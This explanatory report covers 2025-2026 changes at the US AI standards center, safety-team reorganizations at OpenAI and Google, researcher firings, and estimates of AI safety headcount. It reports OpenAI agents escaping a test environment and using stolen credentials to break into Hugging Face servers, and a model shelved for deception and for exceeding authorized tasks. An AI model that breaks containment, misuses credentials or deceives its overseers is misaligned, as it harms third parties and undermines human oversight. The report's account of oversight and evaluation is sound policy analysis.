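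NIST began firing staff on Monday, March 3, and Axios counted 73 probationary employees dismissed that week, about 15% of the number forecast. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and 31 worked elsewhere at NIST. Axios did not report how many, if any, belonged to the institute. Axios's sources said no technical staff lost their jobs. If that is right, none of the institute's engineers or scientists were fired in this round, though it may have lost some administrators or policy staff.

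No official has publicly explained why the number fell so far, but several factors could have saved jobs. Some CHIPS staff kept theirs because the programme was still paying companies. Other agencies had dismissed people and then asked them back, and several lawsuits were challenging the government-wide dismissals. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

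Most of the institute's staff were on probation in March 2025, so the administration could have emptied the institute unusually easily, but it did not. The threat therefore probably came from a general rule about probationary staff rather than an effort to close the institute, even if some officials would have been happy to see it close.

### Who left in 2025

The only well-documented loss is Kelly, who left on February 5, 2025, after a year as the institute's head and two weeks before the first reports of planned cuts. In her farewell message, she wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards organization, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head when the cuts began.

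There is no public count of how many other people resigned, accepted buyouts or left when their posts lapsed. Some of the 424 people on the reported list whom NIST did not dismiss that week may also have left, since the prospect of dismissal gave them a reason to look for another job. Frazier expected the episode to deter experts who might otherwise have joined the government. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the institute was openly recruiting again before the end of the year.

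Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was still the office's head of AI safety in July 2026. Transformer reported that many people considered its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. This suggests that the institute did not lose most of its researchers in 2025, though it may have lost some.

### A new name and seventeen tasks

The administration kept the institute but changed its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely the same, including its work with other countries. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released on June 3, dropped "safety" from the name and announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the statement's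 title called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

The center then received more work. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave it 17 tasks. They covered security research, tests of whether AI systems threaten national security, comparisons with foreign AI, the science of measurement, voluntary standards, and coordination between agencies. Lutnick also made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing.

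Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official, argued during the February scare that even an administration with different policies would need NIST's technical staff to carry them out. The Action Plan supports his argument because it shows the administration relying on the center's testing skills five months later.

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and security experts to register. Some would become federal employees, and others would join as guest researchers or through nonprofits.

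Congress kept the center's budget at $10 million for fiscal 2026, even though the center had much more to do. That comes to about $590,000 for each of its 17 tasks. Testing the most advanced models requires computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

### $10 million, $15 million or $100 million?

Published figures for the center's funding differ by a factor of ten, mainly because some are money it has and others are proposals.

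| Amount per year | Fiscal years | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | Congress's appropriation |
| About $15 million | 2026 | The appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | 2027 to 2032 | The limit in a bill that a House committee has approved |
| $27 million or $28 million | 2027 | The administration's budget request |
| $100 million | 2027 to 2029 | A draft bill, and roughly what Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the center needs |

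The $10 million comes from a statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding this work through the center. The wording sets a maximum for the center's share but no minimum. The same agreement requires agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs, which should make sudden dismissals like those in 2025 harder.

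Transformer's figure of $15 million includes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The center received the loan over two years, so it adds $5 million a year. The loan cannot support permanent posts as a larger appropriation could.

The administration asked for much more. Its fiscal 2027 request, sent to Congress in April 2026, would raise the center's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Slides by NIST's budget office put the total at $28 million (Gates and Szakal (2026), *NIST Budget Update*). The difference seems to come from a technical adjustment. NIST's AI budget would rise by $17 million, of which $16.053 million expands the center and $0.947 million adjusts the previous year's figure. Adding only the expansion to the center's base of about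 $11 million gives $27 million, while adding the full $17 million, as the slides do, gives $28 million.

The administration also requested 34 new posts for AI work, proposing to expand the center while cutting NIST's total budget by 53.8%. Much of that cut came from leaving out one-off projects that members of Congress had added. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would still fall by about 28%, from $1,183.9 million to $854 million.

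Obernolte, a California Republican, went further at a hearing on July 22, 2026, where he said the center would need "closer to $100 million a year", an estimate based on its duties. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more resources and said the government struggles to recruit experts who can earn much more at private companies.

Britain's spending suggests that the estimate is not too high. Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the center's funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer included the loan in the center's funding, for a total of $15 million, while the Associated Press excluded it and used $10 million. The two ratios therefore imply similar British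 budgets, of about $90 million and $80 million.

### Two directors in three months

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the center. He was lead author on OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper and had since worked at Anthropic. He started on Monday, April 20, 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The *Post*'s anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Earlier that year, the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

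The Commerce Department described the change more gently. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. A recent job at Anthropic could raise a fair question about conflicts of interest, since the center tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, but the department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him.

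His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he took over (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He resigned after three months. The department confirmed his departure on July 20, and *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (Axios, 2026) quoted an official who said the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the center.

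Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, disputed this account in a letter to Lutnick on August 13. Khanna (2026) cited public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. The evidence is good for Burns but weak for Fall. Raman took office on June 30, three weeks before Fall left, which fits the department's claim that Fall was filling in. CyberScoop asked about the departure but received no further details.

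In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a new director within weeks. The Associated Press reported on November 8, nearly 16 weeks after Fall's exit, that the center still had no permanent leader.

### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported this on June 9, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had ordered a pause while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The center could still test models internally and share results with other agencies.

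President Trump had signed the executive order on June 2. It asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do work the center was already doing.

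The administration had a serious reason for caution. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, and officials worried that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed public report on models' capabilities which one to use and where its safeguards fail. On this view, the results belong with agencies that handle classified information.

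Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, also objected. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, he accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable but asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that the center had found serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. It had published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on May 1, less than six weeks before the *Journal*'s report.

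Budd's argument is strong because the pause covered more than the security concern could justify. The center could have withheld details of dangerous capabilities and still published general findings, or reports on subjects unrelated to weapons. Under the Action Plan, it was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that the center's latest evaluations no longer included such findings. Two months before officials stopped publication, the administration had requested $5 million to research and publish evaluations of advanced models.

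The pause also had at least one exception. In July NIST posted a preliminary assessment in which the center and its British counterpart found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This is the kind of finding that officials were supposedly worried about, though the British institute's involvement may have made it harder to keep private. The exception shows that the government could release a sensitive result when it wanted to, which makes a blanket pause harder to defend.

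In May the Commerce Department had also taken down the part of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

The *Journal* relied on anonymous sources, but later events support its story. The White House did not deny the order in its published response and said only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Members of Congress from both parties asked about the halt, and in November the Associated Press still said the center had stopped publishing its research.

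### No vacancies

CAISI changed its name again in September 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center's duties did not change, and NIST wrote that the 17 tasks were "as important as ever".

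The institute was no longer recruiting, however. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, lists six teams working on agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, assessments of advanced models, and partnerships. Each entry ends with a notice that the team "is not hiring at this time". The applied systems team still takes part in a separate fellowship programme for visiting researchers.

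Six explicit notices are better evidence of a halt in hiring than an empty vacancies page, because someone had to write them. The notices do not show who made the decision or why. The center may have been waiting for its 2027 budget or a permanent director, or a higher official may have imposed a freeze. Nine months after NIST advertised for engineers and scientists, the center had the same 17 tasks and no open positions on any of its teams.

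### Closer to the White House

In October the administration prepared to have three of the center's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026), which relayed a report in *The Information*. The three officials' names are not public. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, described the arrangement as informal. According to NIST's careers page, the center reports directly to NIST's director, so its official place in the government has not changed.

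White House and Commerce Department officials gave different explanations. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, in about April. If so, the White House was already helping to run the center around the time it removed Burns, and before the order to stop publishing.

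There is a good argument for the move, because independence is of little use to a testing office that nobody consults. In summer 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and then delayed and later approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The center appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. The White House also left the center off the list of agencies in "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and access to advanced models, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that being closer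 to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily tell if it did, because Cairncross, one of the two officials to whom the staff would report, had helped stop the center's publications.

Judging by Britain's AI Security Institute, an institute can work closely with political leaders and still have its findings made public. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the center found. The center may have reported some privately, but other researchers can use the British findings because they are public.

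### Would a law protect it?

The executive branch created the center, so a president could probably dissolve it without asking Congress. Several bills would write it into law.

The most ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop, and let the center pay technical experts more. It would also move the center out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI companies. But its authority would expire three years after the law took effect, ArcaMax reported. The draft would override many state AI laws, and it lost most of its Democratic support as a result.

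A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has done better. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25. It would make the center permanent, with $20 million a year, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the old acronym. A draft dated June 16, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department or make it its own agency.

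The House Science Committee was more willing to give the center new work than new money. Its record of the meeting shows that members approved, by voice vote, amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how AI systems reach their answers, and trends in AI that does AI research. Obernolte had withdrawn his $100 million amendment because, he said, the right amount was still unknown. Transformer's sources cited a rule that prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by House appropriators, which was then $20 million. Both explanations may be true. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman said the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed, but that he did not want to endanger the bill.

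A law would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want secure jobs. It would do less to protect the center's independence. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the broader draft would have the commerce secretary appoint the director. Unless Congress also limited the secretary's power to remove the director, a future director could still lose the job within a week, as Burns did. A larger budget would not by itself give the public access to the center's findings. Congress would have to require publication, with exceptions for results that are dangerous to release.

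### People, leadership and public findings

The documented staff losses are small for an office that the press described as gutted in February 2025. Kelly, Burns and Fall have left the top post, and the Associated Press mentioned other "departures" in November 2026 without saying how many. If those were mostly senior researchers, the damage could be considerable. But the center has kept testing models throughout, and according to the available accounts, none of its technical staff were lost in the 2025 dismissals.

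The center's larger losses came in 2026 and would not appear in a headcount: a permanent director who could defend its work, most of its ability to publish, and some of its independence from the White House. For the AI safety field, the publication halt probably matters most, because companies and independent researchers can no longer learn much from tests that the government still pays for. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check compliance. If it gave the job to the center under the present rules, the public might never see the results.

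The administration could reverse these losses quickly by allowing publication again with a single instruction and appointing a director within weeks. A research team would take years to rebuild once its members had dispersed. The center's specialists could find well-paid jobs elsewhere, and they may leave even without layoffs if they conclude that nobody will read or act on their work. No team is hiring, so the center could not readily replace them.

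## Safety teams merged, split or moved at OpenAI and Google in 2026

OpenAI and Google reorganized several safety teams in 2026 with few or no reported job losses, so headcount is a poor measure of whether those teams can still do as much as before. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that autumn, and another safety employee resigned. None of these departures was a budget cut.

### The mission alignment team

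OpenAI created its mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A month later, the team took over some projects from the disbanded AGI Readiness team. Early in 2026, OpenAI disbanded mission alignment and transferred its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

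Achiam left the company in July, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Any project that came from AGI Readiness had therefore lost two teams in about 16 months, and then the manager who took it on.

This kind of work can shrink even if no one is dismissed. If each of the seven kept one day a week for their old projects, together they would do the work of 1.4 full-time employees. That is a fifth of what the team did before, and it would be less if their new managers needed that day for other work. But a separate team of seven cannot do much to promote a mission across a company of thousands, and its members may have more influence inside the teams that build things.

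### One executive for research and safety

On July 10, *Wired* reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving as the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took a new post as vice president of research and safety. It also reports that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one.

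Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. His work covered model alignment, training methods that reward a model for following written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI kept the staff he had managed when he left. It is unclear whether he left because of the restructuring or OpenAI restructured because he was leaving.

According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. If a research manager wants to train a model sooner and a safety manager wants longer tests, the dispute now goes to Glaese, who is responsible for both. She can stop a research project without persuading another department. But if she chooses speed, the head of safety can object only by appealing to someone above Glaese.

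### Was Preparedness disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its leadership had been unsettled for some time. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team in July 2024 and gave up the role in spring 2025 to become an intern at the company, because he wanted to build things again.

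In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's summary of the story, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI had divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock-market listing. On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

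The two accounts agree on most facts. The work continues, and separate senior people lead on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement (the ability of AI systems to help build better ones). OpenAI added that these leads all report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". Nobody appears to have lost a job.

The disagreement is about whether these people still form a team. In practice, a team has a shared plan and someone who combines its members' findings. OpenAI's statement named Jain and the three subjects but no head of Preparedness, which fits the newspaper's description slightly better. But if the three leads meet every week and write a joint assessment for Jain, "disbanded" is too strong. Constantin thought the real change was that no single team had an overall view any longer. She did not ask OpenAI for comment before publishing, which she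 later acknowledged was a mistake.

The procedures remained in use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level of danger requires. On September 1, a month after the reported disbanding, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the rating required the company to add stronger safeguards before releasing it.

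OpenAI's staff were therefore still testing for catastrophic risks and willing to give the company's own product an alarming rating. This is good evidence that the cybersecurity work continued, but much weaker evidence that anyone still compares the cybersecurity findings with those on biology and self-improvement.

### Google's responsibility team

In the summer of 2026, Google was moving staff in the opposite direction, transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, which builds its most advanced models, and into global affairs, which handles matters such as law and government policy. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, described fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

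The worry about access is that a safety team in another department usually has to make a formal request for information about a new model, and may not know what to ask for. Learning about models later would delay the team in spotting their dangers.

Leaving DeepMind makes the team independent of the managers whose models it judges. But the move may also create a new conflict of interest, because global affairs has to defend Google to governments and the public, and so has its own reasons to dislike bad news.

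The move could also help with part of the work. Whether a use of a model is acceptable depends partly on the law and on what regulators expect, and the lawyers and policy staff in global affairs know more about both than most engineers. How much Google loses therefore depends on what the 90 people do. If, hypothetically, 30 test unreleased models and 60 write rules for how people may use the finished ones, the transfer puts the testing at risk but may improve the rules.

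### Three dismissals

On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

Two of the three researchers had helped investigate OpenAI's most serious accident of the summer. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).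 OpenAI then let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the researchers' accounts of being fired. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

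OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had accessed an executive's email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarized reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, Wang replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting. She said she had asked IT to remove it, but nobody did, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

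OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions to safety and said the company did not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken.

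Much of the dispute is about whether the policies were clear. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, which they published on October 8, that the company was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Korbak believed he was following the rules, and Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. People working quickly under changing rules can easily break one in good faith, but a company can still have good reason to object, especially if the information would help a competitor or an attacker.

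The researchers believe these reasons were a pretext. All three had posted on X in September about safety or the pace of AI development, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety can catch up. The timing is suggestive, but in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown. Presumably most of them kept their jobs, so speaking out cannot be the whole explanation.

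OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees, but without details outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Achiam, by then a former employee himself, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

OpenAI lost three researchers, including its technical contact with METR, but the dismissals could have a larger effect on those who stayed. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal until that week. They are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has measured the effect, but a safety researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong would have good reason to hesitate before calling METR.

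Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. On September 12 Sam Altman had promised more access for outside evaluators, and the dismissed researchers' letter had urged the company to keep that promise.

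### A resignation over culture

David Robinson's resignation became public on October 3, two days after the first report of the dismissals, but there is no known connection between them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) noted that TechCrunch reported no link. Robinson left by choice and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*.

He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on catastrophic risk. OpenAI lost both him and its head of safety systems in less than three months. The framework remains in force, but someone else will have to interpret it in cases its drafters did not foresee.

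Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to take the kind of care taken at nuclear power plants. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quoted him as writing that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

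Some readers were less sympathetic, and one proposed that everybody who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This would be useful if Robinson were asking people to take his word about secret events. But his main argument relies on a public accident, the Hugging Face attack, and on a way of working that OpenAI openly calls "iterative deployment", so readers can judge both without knowing what he earned.

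If he is right that the problem is a constant rush from one launch to the next, reorganizing teams alone may not solve it, because separate and integrated safety teams will both run short of time. According to NPR, the attack also contributed to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September. OpenAI's reorganizations had never affected that researcher, so the reorganizations cannot explain every departure in 2026.

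### Close to the models, or apart from them?

Companies integrate safety staff because much of the work takes place before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containing models in closed test environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely while OpenAI's own staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release. A separate review team that first sees a model shortly before launch can approve it or try to block it, but is too late to suggest a different way of training it. A delay is also expensive by then, so the team will be under pressure to approve.

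The usual objection to dividing the work by subject is that nobody combines the results. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of a serious accident is below 5%. The leads for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement each correctly find a 4% chance in their own area, so each approves the release. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, more than twice the limit.

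Some dangers also involve more than one field. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed both the skill to break into its servers and a tendency to do things that nobody had authorized. A cybersecurity specialist can measure the skill, and an alignment researcher can study the tendency. A model with only one of the two may be safe to use, so someone has to notice when a new model has both.

OpenAI would presumably answer that all three leads report to Jain, who can combine their work. That is reasonable if she has the time and a few people to help her. But she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and her department reports to an executive with research goals to meet.

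Critics also worry about losing an independent voice, a concern they raised both when OpenAI moved its safety staff toward research and when Google moved its team away from it. Both complaints can be right, because distance from the laboratory does not make a team independent. Independence depends more on whether the team's manager gains or loses from bad news, and whether the team can take a finding to somebody else if that manager ignores it. A company could leave its specialists among the researchers and have a small separate group combine their findings and report to the board. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee, but the three dismissed researchers sent their letter to it and other bodies after they had lost their jobs. A route to the board protects safety work only if people use it earlier and can do so without fear.

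### The model OpenAI shelved

One test of these arguments is what OpenAI did after the reorganizations. On September 28 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Jain said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

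This episode supports integrating safety teams with research. Less than three months after OpenAI put safety under a research executive, its safety staff found a serious problem, and the company gave up a launch because of it. Jain explained the decision publicly, which suggests that her job carries some authority.

The older arrangement also has a flawed record. According to both the *Financial Times* and OpenAI, Preparedness was still a team when the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, though someone else may have been responsible for securing that test environment.

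But the shelving tests only part of the argument. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on alignment, which is about how a model behaves. Preparedness assessed dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model can do if it misbehaves or somebody misuses it. A failed alignment test therefore cannot show whether OpenAI would catch a danger that spans biology and cybersecurity, the kind critics expect a divided team to miss.

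OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had attacked another company that summer, and a further accident would have been disastrous for its reputation, so even a weak safety organization might have persuaded it to wait. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a well-run integrated department would have stopped a model like this 80% of the time, and a poorly run one, helped by the public attention, 60% of the time. Someone who began with no opinion about which kind OpenAI has should now put the chance that it is well run at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. It would take five such cases, each judged separately, to raise this to 81%. A single case is weak evidence whenever a poorly run department would also have stopped the model fairly often.

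The delay was also short. The News International reported in early October that OpenAI was pausing training. At the end of that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and continue the pause until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). A delay of weeks is much easier than giving up a product while competitors sell theirs, and OpenAI has not yet faced that choice in public.

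Outsiders hear about launches a company cancels, but rarely about internal warnings it overrules. The new embedded assessors could help bring such warnings to light, since they work on site and OpenAI's protocols for them cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Outsiders would learn far more from a published finding that a warning reached Glaese and stopped a launch, or never got past a subject lead, than from the shelving of one model.

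## The losses set against the growth of the field

The best-documented closures of AI safety teams each involved about 40 people or fewer. Over the same years the field probably added several hundred people, though nobody has an exact count, and newcomers do not always make up for those who left.

### How many people work on AI safety?

The most detailed public counts come from Stephen McAleese, who measures the field in full-time equivalents (FTEs). In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese counted about 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. By September 2025, McAleese's estimate had risen to about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The total grew by a factor of 2.75 in three years, or about 40% a year on average.

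McAleese made the newer count by listing about 70 technical organizations and 45 to 50 non-technical ones, then guessing from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications how many people at each worked on safety. Readers corrected some of the guesses. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 listed, and Google DeepMind's safety team probably had more than 40 people rather than 30. Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. At Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on the risks of advanced AI.

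The total is probably too low. The list covers organizations known for AI safety, so it misses many university researchers and several Chinese groups. One commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising past figures upward, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200.

The growth rate is even less certain. The 2025 list includes organizations that the 2022 count left out, so comparing them exaggerates growth. McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical figures and got growth of only 21% a year, but he assumed that each group has always had its present staff, so that DeepMind, for example, already had 30 safety researchers when it opened in 2010. This overstates early staffing and understates later growth. Working back from 600 at 21% a year gives about 230 technical FTEs in 2020, which is probably too many.

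Published research has grown even faster. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, the number of accepted papers on AI safety rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, so the counts are approximate, but classification errors could hardly explain a hundredfold increase. Most of the growth came from outside the specialized organizations. Known safety groups or funders could be linked to 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but to only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026, or 16%. A count based on organizations would miss many of the people who wrote these papers.

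Counts of safety staff inside companies also depend on the definition used. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. McAleese's list has about 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, who would fill fewer than half the seats. But the AI responsibility team that Google moved out of DeepMind in 2026 had 90 members, three times McAleese's figure for DeepMind. Whether such a team counts as safety staff depends on how much of its work concerns advanced AI rather than ordinary products.

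### Five months of growth

If everyone in five of the teams that closed, shrank or broke up had left AI safety for good, the field would have lost about 104 people. FHI had about 40 people at its peak, MIRI's research team about 20, Superalignment about 27 including its two leaders, the Center for AI Policy ten and OpenAI's mission alignment team seven.

By McAleese's counts, the field grew by about 700 FTEs between 2022 and 2025, or 233 a year. At that rate, it would replace all 104 people in a little over five months. If half of the apparent growth came from finding groups that already existed, it would take about eleven months. The field lost far fewer than 104 people, since many of them went on to other safety work.

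Several groups have published plans to add more people than some of these teams lost. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 during 2026, start a technical governance division and train at least 20 fellows a year. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and expected to grow by another 50% in 2026, which would bring it to 42. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought expected to add at least three researchers and gave two budgets for 2026, $4.1 million for about 13 FTEs or $5.1 million for 16.

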